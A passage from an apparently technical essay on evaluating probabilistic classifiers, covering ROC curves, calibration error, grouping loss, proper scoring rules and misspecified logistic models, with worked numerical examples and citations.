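In *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020) used simulations to show that predictions can be distorted without changing the ROC curve. They drew a predictor X from a standard normal distribution and set the true risk to 1/(1 + exp(−X)). They then distorted the predictions in 14 ways, shifting them up, exaggerating them or flattening them in the middle. In one version, a person with a true risk of 73% got a prediction of 58%, and a person with a true risk of 88% got 94%. Every distortion kept the order of the risks, so the ROC curve stayed the same, with an AUC of 0.740.

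They also applied the undistorted model to two new populations. In the first, the predictor had half its original spread but the same relation to the outcome, so the model's probabilities were still correct. In the second, the predictor had its original spread but half its original effect, so the model was overconfident and predicted 88% for people whose true risk was 73%. The AUC was 0.641 in both populations. Halving the spread and halving the effect produce the same distribution of true risks, and the model ranks people in the same order of risk in both cases, so the two ROC curves are identical even though the model equals η only in the first population.

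To detect the difference, Sadatsafavi and colleagues draw a second curve, the model-based ROC curve. They compute it from the predictions alone, counting a person with a predicted risk of 30% as three tenths of a positive case and seven tenths of a negative one. A calibrated model with these predictions would have this curve. In the population with the halved effect, the model-based curve sat well above the actual curve. They prove that a model is calibrated if the two curves coincide in the population and the average prediction equals the prevalence. This test requires the predicted probabilities as well as the actual ROC curve.

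### Same curve, different people

A perfect curve at least fixes the order of the cases. Feng and colleagues prove a lemma that seems at first to show that any two scores with the same curve agree on the order, even if the curve is imperfect. According to the lemma, two probability models have the same ROC curve if and only if one is a strictly monotonic transformation of the other.

But the lemma requires one of the two models to be the true η, and both to have a continuous distribution with positive density all the way from 0 to 1. "Monotonic" must also mean increasing, since 1 − η is a strictly decreasing function of η and has an AUC of 1/6 in the uniform population.

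The proof requires one of the two models to be the true conditional probability, η. Because the curves are equal, every threshold on the other model has a matching threshold on η with the same false and true positive rates. By the Neyman–Pearson argument, only one set of cases reaches that point, apart from differences among cases exactly at the cutoff, so the two thresholds must select the same cases. This holds at every threshold, so the two models rank all cases in the same order. The argument fails below the optimal curve, where many different sets of cases can reach the same point.

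In the table above, for example, groups A and D together contain 180 + 60 = 240 positives and 20 + 140 = 160 negatives. Groups B and C have the same totals, with 140 + 100 = 240 positives and 60 + 100 = 160 negatives. A score that ranks A and D highest and a score that ranks B and C highest therefore both reach the point (0.32, 0.48), although they select none of the same people. If each score gives one value to its top two groups and a single lower value to everyone else, the two ROC curves are identical. Both run straight from (0, 0) to (0.32, 0.48) and then to (1, 1), with an AUC of 0.58.

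The A-and-D score makes two moderate mistakes, leaving out the people with η = 0.7 and including those with η = 0.3. The B-and-C score makes one large mistake, leaving out the people with η = 0.9. In the formula for the gap, each score's mistakes add up to 0.08, so each curve is 0.32 below the optimal one. The gap measures this total, and many different sets of mistakes have the same total.

Scores with only two values are artificial, but the same thing happens with continuous ones. Suppose that two blood markers, x₁ and x₂, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the true risk given both is their average:

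η = (x₁ + x₂)/2.

One laboratory ranks patients by x₁ and another by x₂. The two scores have the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 2/3, because the markers play the same role in η. But the scores are statistically independent, so only one in ten of the patients in the top tenth on one marker is also in the top tenth on the other. The sum of the two markers has the optimal ROC curve, with an AUC of 11/15, or about 0.73.

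## Which part of the distance the ROC curve measures exactly

If two scores have the same ROC curve in the same population, they are equally far from η after recalibration, which replaces each score value with r, the actual frequency of positives among the people who have it. This is true even if the scores select entirely different people, as the score that favours groups A and D and the score that favours groups B and C do. This result is the best argument for the closeness claim.

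### Calibration error and grouping loss

A model's error for one person, p̂ − η, is the sum of p̂ − r and r − η. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, 2(p̂ − r)(r − η). Among people who share a score, p̂ and r are constant and η averages r, so the cross term averages zero. This leaves

E(p̂ − η)² = E(p̂ − r)² + E(r − η)².

Recalibrating the scores removes the calibration error, E(p̂ − r)². The grouping loss, E(r − η)², arises when people with different true probabilities get the same score. It equals Var(η) − Var(r) because r is the average of η at each score.

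Meteorologists have split the Brier score in a similar way since the 1960s. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg extended the split in 1983 to proper scoring rules in general.

Here are models from the population where η is uniform between 0 and 1.

| Model | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |
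| √x | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |
| four steps | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1/2 for everyone | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| x/100 | 0.327 | 0 | 0.327 |

The three models with no grouping loss are the ones with the optimal curve. All of their error is calibration error, which doesn't affect the curve.

In the five-group example, Var(η) is 0.08. The score that favours A and D and the score that favours B and C each have an r of 0.6 for two fifths of the people and 0.433 for the rest. Var(r) is therefore 0.0067 and the grouping loss 0.0733 for both scores, but the loss comes from different groups. About half of the A-and-D score's loss comes from A and D, because it gives the same value to people with η = 0.9 and η = 0.3. Nearly all of the B-and-C score's loss comes from the other three groups.

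### Reading the grouping loss off the curve

The ROC curve and the prevalence determine the distribution of r. On any small piece of the curve, the true positive rate rises by some amount ΔTPR and the false positive rate by ΔFPR. The people on that piece make up a share

m = π·ΔTPR + (1 − π)·ΔFPR

of the population, and a fraction r = π·ΔTPR/m of them are positive. In the five-group example the curve runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.32, 0.48). With π = 0.5 this piece contains 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.4 of the population, and r is 0.24/0.4 = 0.6.

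The same calculation works for smooth curves. The optimal curve in the uniform population is TPR = 2√α − α, whose slope at a false positive rate of α is 1/√α − 1. That slope corresponds to r = 1 − √α, and the share of people above the threshold there is √α. As the share rises from 0 to 1, r falls linearly from 1 to 0, so r is uniform. Its variance is therefore 1/12, calculated without using the scores themselves.

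Var(r) gives the grouping loss up to the constant Var(η), which is the same for all models that use the same features. The difference in grouping loss between two such models is the difference between their values of Var(r), which anyone with the two curves and the prevalence can compute exactly. If the models use different features, the same subtraction works with η defined as the true probability given all the features of both.

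To compute the calibration error too, we need only the distribution of the scores in addition to the ROC curve and the prevalence. Gneiting and Vogel prove that these three together determine the joint distribution of score and label.

In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues estimate both parts for several agencies' forecasts of the chance of a solar flare of at least a certain strength on the next day. Such flares occurred on 30.3% of the 577 days in the comparison, so a constant forecast of 30.3% has a Brier score of 0.211. Each forecast's Brier score is 0.211 plus its miscalibration minus its discrimination, where discrimination is an estimate of Var(r).

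| Source | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA (United States) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

The Dublin forecast has a higher ROC curve than the Korean one but a worse Brier score, because it predicts flares too often. The curves correctly rank the two forecasts by grouping loss, which is about 0.017 lower for Dublin. After recalibration, the Brier scores would be about 0.159 for Dublin and 0.176 for the Korean forecast. These estimates are slightly optimistic, since the recalibration used the same 577 days as the evaluation.

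A low calibration error alone doesn't show that a classifier is close to the true conditional probabilities either. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of American recessions one quarter ahead and found that one individual forecaster was better calibrated than the average of all forecasters in the survey, with a miscalibration of 0.019 against 0.045. But the average had about twice the discrimination (0.104 against 0.053) and a better Brier score.

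Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, object to the common practice of reporting a calibration error alongside accuracy or AUC. If one system is better calibrated and the other has the higher AUC, the two numbers don't show which system has better probabilities. They recommend comparing systems by the average of a proper scoring rule, and using calibration measures only to find out whether a system needs recalibrating.

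### When a higher curve does mean a closer model

If two models are both calibrated and one ROC curve dominates the other, the model with the dominating curve is closer to the true conditional probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, for two calibrated forecasts, these statements are equivalent: the first forecast is sharper than the second, its ROC curve dominates, and it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule and better under some. Roughly, a sharper forecast has probabilities more spread out towards 0 and 1. Formally, the expected value of φ(r), where r is the predicted probability, is at least as large for every convex function φ, and larger for some.

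When people are ranked by their forecast, having a higher ROC curve is the same as leaving fewer positives below every cutoff. Because the forecast is calibrated, the expected number of positives in the lowest tenth is the sum of those people's probabilities. A sharper forecast has the same average but lower values at the bottom, so it leaves fewer positives in the lowest tenth, or any other lowest share, and its curve is therefore higher.

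Decisions connect the ROC curve to scoring rules. Suppose a person acts when the forecast is above θ, and loses 2θ for each false positive and 2(1 − θ) for each missed positive. With a calibrated forecast of r, the expected loss is the smaller of 2θ(1 − r) and 2(1 − θ)r. This loss rises linearly in r up to θ and then falls linearly, so it is concave, and spreading out the values of r around the same mean never raises the average loss.

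Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of such losses over the thresholds θ. Equal weights give the Brier score, and weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) give log loss. Reid and Williamson (2009) use this representation in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* to connect scoring rules, ROC curves and measures of the distance between distributions. Related work, beginning with David Blackwell's in the early 1950s, compares experiments for all losses at once.

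A lower expected loss means a smaller distance from η. So if two calibrated models have different ROC curves that don't cross, the one with the higher curve is closer to η in squared distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence and the distance defined by any other strictly proper scoring rule.

Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate this with four independent, normally distributed pieces of information that together determine η. Forecasters know one, two, three or all four pieces, and each reports the correct probability given what they know. Their AUCs and mean squared distances from η are as follows.

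| Pieces known | AUC | Mean squared distance from η |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.116 |

The theorem also explains the earlier counterexample, in which x² has a higher curve than the four-step model but is further from η. The four-step model is calibrated but x² is not, and recalibrating x² gives x, which is η.

When the ROC curves of two calibrated models cross, which model is closer to the true probabilities depends on the proper scoring rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the ROC curves cross exactly as often as the curves that plot each model's loss against the threshold θ. In one of their examples, η is again uniform. One forecast reports 1/2 when η is between 1/4 and 3/4, and reports η exactly otherwise. The other reports η exactly between 1/4 and 3/4, 1/8 below that range, and 7/8 above it. Their ROC curves cross twice.

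The forecast that rounds the ends is nearer to η in mean squared distance (0.003 against 0.010) and also has the lower log loss. But a doctor who treats only patients with a risk above 90% should use the forecast that rounds the middle, because the other forecast never exceeds 87.5% and would lead her to treat nobody.

Pooling data from several places can also make curves cross. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI weather models and a physics-based one at two locations. The three models rank in the same order at both, but some existing methods of combining the locations produce curves that cross. The paper identifies which methods preserve the order.

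### Dents and the concave hull

The theorem compares concave curves, since a calibrated forecast always has one. Other scores can have curves that are not concave, because a higher score sometimes goes with a lower r. A low curve then doesn't imply a large grouping loss. In the uniform population, the score 1 − x ranks everyone backwards and has an AUC of 1/6. But it contains the same information as x, so its grouping loss is zero, and recalibrating it gives η exactly.

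The usual repair is to take the concave hull, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the original. In the earlier example of 1,000 people in three groups, η is 0.8 for 250 people, 0.5 for 500 and 0.2 for 250. Suppose a score puts the high group first, then the low group, then the middle group. Its curve passes through (0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5), and its AUC is 0.575. The hull skips the second point and runs straight from (0.1, 0.4) to (1, 1), which raises the AUC to 0.65. A decision maker reaches this curve by treating the low and middle groups as one group with an r of 0.4, which gives a grouping loss of 0.015.

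Ranking the middle group above the low group does better, with an AUC of 0.725 and no grouping loss. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, describe how to get the better ranking's ROC curve from the dented one alone, by cutting the dented curve into pieces and rejoining them in order of slope, steepest first. They also prove that if a continuous score has a strictly concave curve, no other rule based on that score can do better.

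Sorting by slope requires a curve for the whole population. In a sample where each person has a different score, every piece of the curve is either vertical (a positive case) or horizontal (a negative one). Sorting these pieces by slope would put all the positives first and give an AUC of 1, even for a useless score.

Isotonic regression avoids this by never reversing the order of the scores. It finds the nondecreasing function of the score that fits the labels best. The standard method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, starts with the share of positives at each score value and merges neighbouring values whenever the higher one has the lower share. Gneiting and Vogel apply it to twelve cases with seven score values.

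| Score | Positive | Negative | Share positive | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 (highest) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the scores 2 and 3 are out of order. Merging them gives one positive in three cases, which happens to equal the share at score 4. The merged values are calibrated on these twelve cases, and their ROC curve is the concave hull of the original curve. The AUC rises from 0.78 to 0.81.

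Isotonic regression therefore calibrates the probabilities and makes the curve concave in one step. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend drawing every empirical ROC curve this way, so that the comparison reflects only how well forecasts separate the classes. Pic and colleagues similarly define dominance between forecasts by their concave curves, because one forecast's concave curve can dominate another's even when the original curves cross.

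### The curve that the probabilities imply

Sadatsafavi and colleagues define a model-based ROC curve, the curve implied by the model's own probabilities. It shows the distribution of p̂ in the same way that the actual ROC curve shows the distribution of r.

This explains why a model is calibrated if the two curves coincide and its average prediction equals the prevalence. The share of people above a threshold is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, so points with the same share lie on a downward-sloping line in the ROC diagram. A ROC curve crosses each such line only once, so the two curves have the same true positive rate for the top tenth of people. The predictions for these people therefore add up to the actual number of positives among them. The same is true of every other share, so p̂ must equal r throughout.

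The condition on the average is necessary. In the uniform population, where half the people are positive, a model could give each person the risk of someone at the same percentile in another population. That population has the same densities among positives and negatives but a prevalence of 10%. The model then predicts 25% for a person whose true risk is 90%, and 5% for one whose true risk is 50%. Its implied curve is identical to the actual one, although its predictions are badly wrong.

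Sadatsafavi and colleagues turn the two conditions into a statistical test. One part measures the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and the other measures the area between the two curves. They estimate how large these gaps would be by chance by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the model's probabilities. In simulations with 1,000 people, they distorted the predictions in an S-shape that made moderate risks too moderate and high risks too high. Their test detected the distortion more than 99% of the time. A standard test that fits a straight line between predicted and actual log-odds detected it 22% of the time, because the distortion didn't change the line's slope.

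The implied curve also helps explain why a model's AUC falls in a new population. In one of their examples, a model had an AUC of 0.740 where it was developed and 0.584 in a new population, where the predictor varied half as much and had half the effect. The implied curve in the new population has an AUC of 0.641. The drop from 0.740 to 0.641 comes from the narrower range of patients, and the further drop to 0.584 comes from miscalibration.

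### Why the AUC is not enough, even for calibrated models

When curves don't cross, the higher one also has the larger area, so the AUC ranks calibrated models correctly. When they cross, the AUC can favour the model that is further from η. For a calibrated model, the earlier formula for the best AUC applies with r in place of η:

AUC = 1/2 + E|r − r′| / (4π(1 − π)),

where r and r′ belong to two people drawn independently. The grouping loss depends on Var(r), which is half the average of (r − r′)². The AUC thus averages the gaps between people's probabilities, and the Brier score averages the squares of those gaps, which gives more weight to a few very large ones.

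Suppose the features determine the label completely, so η is always 0 or 1, and half the people are positive. One calibrated model forecasts 0.3 for half the people and 0.7 for the other half. Another calibrated model forecasts 0 for a tenth, 0.5 for eight tenths and 1 for the remaining tenth.

| Measure | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Mean squared distance from η (Brier score) | 0.21 | 0.20 |
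| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Share wrong at a threshold of 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The model with the higher AUC is further from η in both squared distance and log loss. Using it leads to better decisions for anyone whose threshold is between 0.375 and 0.625, and worse decisions for everyone else.

Baranovski explains such disagreements by writing both measures as averages of the Youden index, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate at a cutoff. The AUC is 1/2 plus the average Youden index over all shares of the population that could be acted on, from nobody to everybody, weighted equally. For a calibrated model, the Brier skill score (the proportion by which the model improves on the Brier score of a constant forecast) is the average Youden index over all risk thresholds from 0 to 1.

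For the model that outputs 0.3 or 0.7, the Youden index is 0.4 at any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 and zero at all others, so its average over thresholds is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For the model that outputs 0, 0.5 or 1, the index is 0.2 at every threshold, so the average is 0.20. Averaging over the share of people acted on reverses the order. For the first model, the index is 0.4 at a share of one half and falls linearly to zero as the share goes to zero or one, so the average is 0.2. For the second model, the average is 0.18.

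The weight that the AUC gives each threshold depends on where the model's probabilities lie, which is why the statistician David Hand objects to using the AUC to compare models.

The disagreement can be much larger when positives are rare. With the same two curves and a prevalence of 5%, the AUCs are still 0.70 and 0.68, but the Brier skill scores are 0.035 and 0.20. The model with the lower AUC identifies a fifth of the positives with certainty, while the other model never reports a risk above 11%.

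Some families of models have ROC curves that never cross, and within such a family a higher AUC means a lower grouping loss. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) study logistic regression on features that are normally distributed in each class with the same covariance. The direction of the model's weights determines how far apart it places the two classes, relative to the spread within each. This separation determines the ROC curve, the AUC and the grouping loss. The length of the weights affects only how extreme the probabilities are. The model is calibrated when the length matches the separation, which rescaling the weights can achieve as long as the model scores the positive class higher on average.

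### Grouping loss in neural networks

ROC curves can show which of two models has the smaller grouping loss, but not whether either loss is small, because Var(η) is unknown. The Brier score has the same limitation, so *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss.

Suppose 70% of the cases with a score near 0.7 are positive, and some feature divides these cases into two equal groups with 60% and 80% positives. Then η varies among the cases, and the grouping loss within them is at least 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to find such groups in one half of the data and measure the frequency of positives in each group on the other half. They then subtract the variation expected by chance and the variation caused by putting nearby scores in the same bin.

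They applied the method to 15 image-recognition networks trained on the standard ImageNet photographs. The score is the network's confidence in its top guess, and the label is whether that guess is correct. They found little or no grouping loss on the ordinary test photographs, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. One network remained strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others even after isotonic recalibration had calibrated it overall.

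A language model that sorted questions by topic followed the same pattern. It had grouping loss on five topics it had not seen in training and showed no sign of it on five it had seen. Since the estimates are lower bounds, the networks may have some grouping loss on familiar data that the decision trees did not find.

ROC curves could not have replaced these estimates. Each network makes different mistakes, so the label "the guess is correct" differs between networks. Each network therefore has its own η, and Var(η) no longer cancels in a comparison of their curves.

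Berta and colleagues track the loss that remains after the best possible recalibration, which is easier to estimate than the grouping loss. It equals the grouping loss plus the unavoidable loss of η, so the two differ by the same constant for all models with the same features and labels. Trying every possible recalibration would overfit badly, so they use temperature scaling, which multiplies the model's log-odds by a single number chosen on validation data. With two classes, this keeps the cases in the same order, so it changes neither the ROC curve nor the grouping loss.

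In a network learning to classify small images, the calibration error and the rest of the loss were lowest at different stages of training. Once a network separates its training examples almost perfectly, further training pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. It becomes overconfident on new images, although it may still be getting better at telling them apart. Stopping when the validation loss is lowest is therefore a compromise that minimises neither part of the loss.

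Berta and colleagues propose stopping training when the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then recalibrating. On image data, this gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest ordinary validation loss, even when they recalibrated both models. On tabular data, it helped in most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results for smaller data sets were less clear. The models chosen this way often also had a higher AUC.

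## When the model class does not contain the truth

Fitting a model means choosing a member of a class, such as all logistic regressions on age, and the class may not contain η. In a logistic regression on age alone, predicted risk either rises or falls steadily with age. If newborns and the very old are both at higher risk than people in between, no member of the class is right, however much data there is. Statisticians call such a class misspecified.

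### What a fitted model converges to

A fitting program searches the class for the member with the lowest average loss on a sample. As the sample grows, each member's average loss approaches its expected loss. Under standard conditions, the fitted model therefore approaches the member with the lowest expected loss, which Feng and colleagues write as q(x). If the class contains η, then q = η for every strictly proper scoring rule, because η has the lowest expected loss under all of them.

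If the class does not contain η, the limit depends on the loss. Log loss leads to the member with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from η, and the Brier score leads to the member with the smallest mean squared distance. Maximising the AUC leads to the member with the smallest AUC regret. For scores that are weighted sums of the features, Feng and colleagues define the AUC limit as the weights that maximise the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

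*Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) studies this dependence for quantities such as a variance, which can be calculated from the averages of X and X². Suppose that X has mean 4 and variance 9, and that the class consists of Poisson distributions, whose mean and variance are always equal. Fitting only the average of X gives a Poisson mean of 4. Fitting only the average of X², which is 25, gives about 4.5. A loss that combines the two gives a value in between that depends on their weights. If the class contained the true distribution, the weights would not matter. In most of Hu and Kash's simulations, the estimate of the target moved steadily in one direction as a weight grew, and it was often best to give one of the quantities no weight.

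Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, study proper scoring rules for yes-or-no outcomes in terms of the weights they place on decision thresholds. Log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 than squared error does, so a model fitted by log loss will give up more accuracy elsewhere to avoid a confident mistake.

### The best fit can rank worse than chance

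Here are 1,000 made-up people with a single feature x.

| x | People | η | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 0.7 | 336 | 144 |
| 1 | 480 | 0.3 | 144 | 336 |
| 10 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 |

A logistic regression on x estimates the risk as p̂ = 1/(1 + exp(−a − bx)), which can only rise or only fall as x increases, so it cannot match the true risk, which falls and then rises.

To find the sign of the slope b that log loss prefers, start with b = 0, where everyone gets the prevalence, 0.52. For a small change in b, the expected log loss changes by −Cov(x, Y) times that change. The covariance is

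E(xY) − E(x)E(Y) = 0.544 − 0.88 × 0.52 = 0.086,

so a small positive slope lowers the loss. The expected log loss is a convex function of a and b, which means that its minimum must also have a positive slope. The fitted model therefore ranks the people with x = 1 above those with x = 0, although their true risk is less than half as high. Its AUC is 0.354. Any negative slope reverses the order and gives 0.646, while η itself gives 0.723.

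The table compares the logistic regression with the lowest log loss, the one with the lowest squared error, and a model that predicts the prevalence for everyone.

| Model | p̂ at x = 0 | p̂ at x = 1 | p̂ at x = 10 | Excess log loss | Mean squared distance from η | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.723 |
| Best by log loss | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
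| Best by squared error | 0.70 | 0.30 | almost 0 | 0.644 | 0.040 | 0.646 |
| Prevalence for everyone | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.106 | 0.048 | 0.5 |

The model that squared error selects has almost exactly the right probabilities for 96% of the people. It also gives a risk of about one in ten million to the 40 people who are certain to be positive. The Brier score charges at most 1 for each of those 40 mistakes, but log loss charges about 16. Both losses are proper, and they still disagree about which of the two models is closer to η. (Fitting a logistic curve by squared error is also treacherous in practice, because the loss has a second, shallower minimum with a positive slope. A program that starts from a flat line will end up there.)

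The AUC and squared error give the same order, but the AUC does not distinguish among the models with a negative slope, which all have an AUC of 0.646. One of them has a slope so slight that it predicts about 0.52 for everyone, and it is further from η, in both log loss and squared error, than the model with an AUC of 0.354.

The log-loss fit ranks so badly because a few people have an extreme value of x. If those 40 people had x = 5 instead of x = 10, the covariance would be slightly negative and logistic regression would choose the better order. The covariance changes sign at x = 5.5. Recoding the feature this way doesn't change η, its ROC curve, or the AUC of each order.

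The log-loss model still gives each of the three groups its own score, so its grouping loss is zero, and recalibration that ignored the order of the scores would recover η. Isotonic recalibration can't reverse the order, so it merges the people with x = 0 and x = 1 and raises the AUC only to 0.54.

Adding x² as a second feature ends the disagreement. The log-odds a + bx + cx² can match 0.7 and 0.3 exactly and give a probability as close to 1 as we like at x = 10. Optimizing log loss, squared error or the AUC then gives the same ranking as η, with an AUC of 0.723. This is Feng and colleagues' favourable case, in which one candidate contains the truth.

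### The best curve that a class can reach

Liu and Zhu's definition of the optimal ROC curve also works for a class that does not contain η. The curve is then the class's Pareto frontier, the set of points that no classifier in the class can beat on one rate without doing worse on the other.

In the example, thresholding a logistic regression lets us act on everyone above some value of x or on everyone below it. Apart from acting on nobody, we have the following choices.

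| Act on people with | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| x = 10 | 0 | 0.077 |
| x = 0 | 0.30 | 0.646 |
| x = 1 or 10 | 0.70 | 0.354 |
| x = 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.923 |
| any x | 1 | 1 |

The frontier consists of the points (0, 0.077), (0.30, 0.646) and (1, 1). Using η, a decision maker could act on the people with x = 10 and x = 0 and get a true positive rate of 0.723 at the same false positive rate of 0.30. No cutoff on x can select those two groups without also selecting the people with x = 1.

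This frontier is not the ROC curve of any member of the class. Acting only on people with x = 10 requires a positive slope, while acting only on those with x = 0 requires a negative one. Moving from the first point to the second means no longer acting on the 40 people who are certain to be positive, but with η, raising the false positive rate only adds people to the group acted on.

### Three ways to trace the curve

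Liu and Zhu analyse three methods for producing a ROC curve. For each α, the constrained method searches the class for the classifier with the highest true positive rate among those with a false positive rate of at most α. The weighted method fits a model for each w, weighting false positives by w and missed positives by 1 − w. The cutoff method fits one model and varies its threshold. It needs by far the least computation, and most published ROC curves use it.

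If the class contains every possible function of the features, all three methods can reach the optimal curve. The Neyman–Pearson lemma proves this for the constrained method. The proof from costs shows it for the weighted method, because the best rule is to act when η > w, so varying w produces every threshold on η. Where many cases share the same η, the curve has a straight segment. The weighted method may find only the ends of that segment and perhaps one point between them, but joining these points recovers the rest.

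In practice, people replace the count of errors, called the 0/1 loss, with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise. The weighted method still works if the surrogate is classification-calibrated, which means that whenever η is not one half, the best score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score overall. The term does not refer to calibrated probabilities.

The cutoff method needs further conditions, because one fitted score has to put all the cases in the right order. Liu and Zhu prove that the score does this if η varies continuously and the surrogate is differentiable, strictly decreasing and strictly convex. Logistic loss meets the conditions on the surrogate. With equal weights, its best score at each x is the log-odds ln(η/(1 − η)), which rises with η.

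The hinge loss of support vector machines (SVMs) does not qualify. Its best score is +1 wherever η > w and −1 wherever η < w, so shifting the threshold gives only one useful point on the ROC curve. In the population where η is uniform between 0 and 1, equal weights give the point (0.25, 0.75) and an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for η. Liu and Zhu advise against using the cutoff method with SVMs for this reason, even when the class is large, in the *Supplementary Material* to their paper.

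### Why restricting the class breaks two of the methods

The arguments for the weighted and cutoff methods rely on choosing the best score separately at each x. A restricted class does not allow this, because changing a parameter to improve the score at x = 0 can also change the score at x = 10.

The constrained method does not depend on that step. If a point on the frontier has false positive rate u and true positive rate v, the search with α = u returns v, because any classifier in the class with a false positive rate of at most u and a true positive rate above v would beat that point. This holds for any class, given the technical condition that the set of attainable points is closed.

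In the three-group example, the cutoff method applied to the fitted logistic regression produces the points (0, 0.077), (0.70, 0.354) and (1, 1). The middle point is far worse than (0.30, 0.646). The weighted method with log loss does no better. The fitted slope is positive whenever positives have a higher average x than negatives. Here the averages are 1.05 and 0.70, and reweighting the two classes does not change them. So every reweighted fit has a positive slope, and none of them acts only on the people with x = 0.

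The weighted method finds all three frontier points here if it minimises the 0/1 loss itself, but in other problems it can miss some. Minimising a weighted error amounts to sliding a straight line down from the top left of the ROC diagram until it touches an attainable point. If the frontier has a dent, the line touches the points on either side and never those inside it. Liu and Zhu demonstrate this numerically with three normally distributed features and a restricted range of weights on each. Missing these points matters little if randomising is allowed, since choosing at random between the points on either side of a dent does better than any point inside it. But randomising cannot recover every point that a surrogate loss misses. In the three-group example, the line joining the other two frontier points has a true positive rate of only 0.354 at a false positive rate of 0.30, where the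 missing point has 0.646.

Another of Liu and Zhu's examples shows how a linear score can fail even with well-behaved features. Half the cases are positive. Both features are normally distributed, with mean 1 among positives and −1 among negatives. The first feature has variance 8 among positives and 1 among negatives, while the second has variance 4 among positives and 16 among negatives. (The features are also correlated, positively among positives and negatively among negatives.)

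At a false positive rate of 5%, a classifier using only the first feature detects 55% of the positives, and one using only the second detects 1%. Detecting 95% of the positives requires a false positive rate of 63% with the second feature and above 99% with the first. The best weights for the features therefore depend on whether the user wants few false alarms or few missed positives. The constrained method can choose new weights for each α, but the cutoff method must use the same weights for every α. Liu and Zhu drew many linear classifiers at random to map the attainable region, and found that the curves from the cutoff method and from weighted logistic regression both lay below its edge.

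*Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) makes the related objection that the usual guarantee for surrogate losses covers only the class of all measurable functions, which nobody uses. The paper instead gives bounds for a particular class, limiting how far a model can fall short on the target loss given how far it falls short on the surrogate. In the three-group example, the fitted model has the lowest log loss in the class but an AUC 0.29 below the best in the class, so no such bound can shrink to zero with the surrogate's shortfall. There is also no universally best surrogate to switch to. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) defines precisely what "best" could mean and shows that some pairs of convex surrogates cannot be ranked.

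### How much the method matters in data

The guarantee for the constrained method applies to the 0/1 loss, which is hard to minimise. If a convex surrogate replaces it and the set of scores is also convex, the constrained problem becomes equivalent to a weighted one and fails in the same ways. Liu and Zhu therefore use the ψ-loss, min(1, max(0, 1 − z)), where z is the score for positive cases and minus the score for negative cases. This loss is 0 when the score is right by a margin of at least 1, and it never exceeds 1. They have no proof that the constrained method with this loss reaches the frontier.

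They compared five procedures on simulated samples of 2,000 cases, half of them positive on average, and averaged the curves over 100 samples. Three were linear: the constrained method with the ψ-loss, and the weighted and cutoff methods with an SVM. The other two were the weighted and cutoff methods with a kernel SVM, which can fit curved boundaries.

In one setting, the two classes had the same covariance, so a linear score had the optimal ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.84. All five procedures performed almost identically. The other setting was the example with unequal variances, where η is not an increasing function of any linear score. There the kernel SVMs had the highest curves, and the constrained method was the best of the three linear procedures.

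The kernel SVM with shifted thresholds did well despite the warning about SVMs. That warning concerns the limit in which the score takes only the values +1 and −1. A kernel SVM fitted to 2,000 cases has a smooth score, which probably still contains a good deal of information about how the cases rank by conditional probability.

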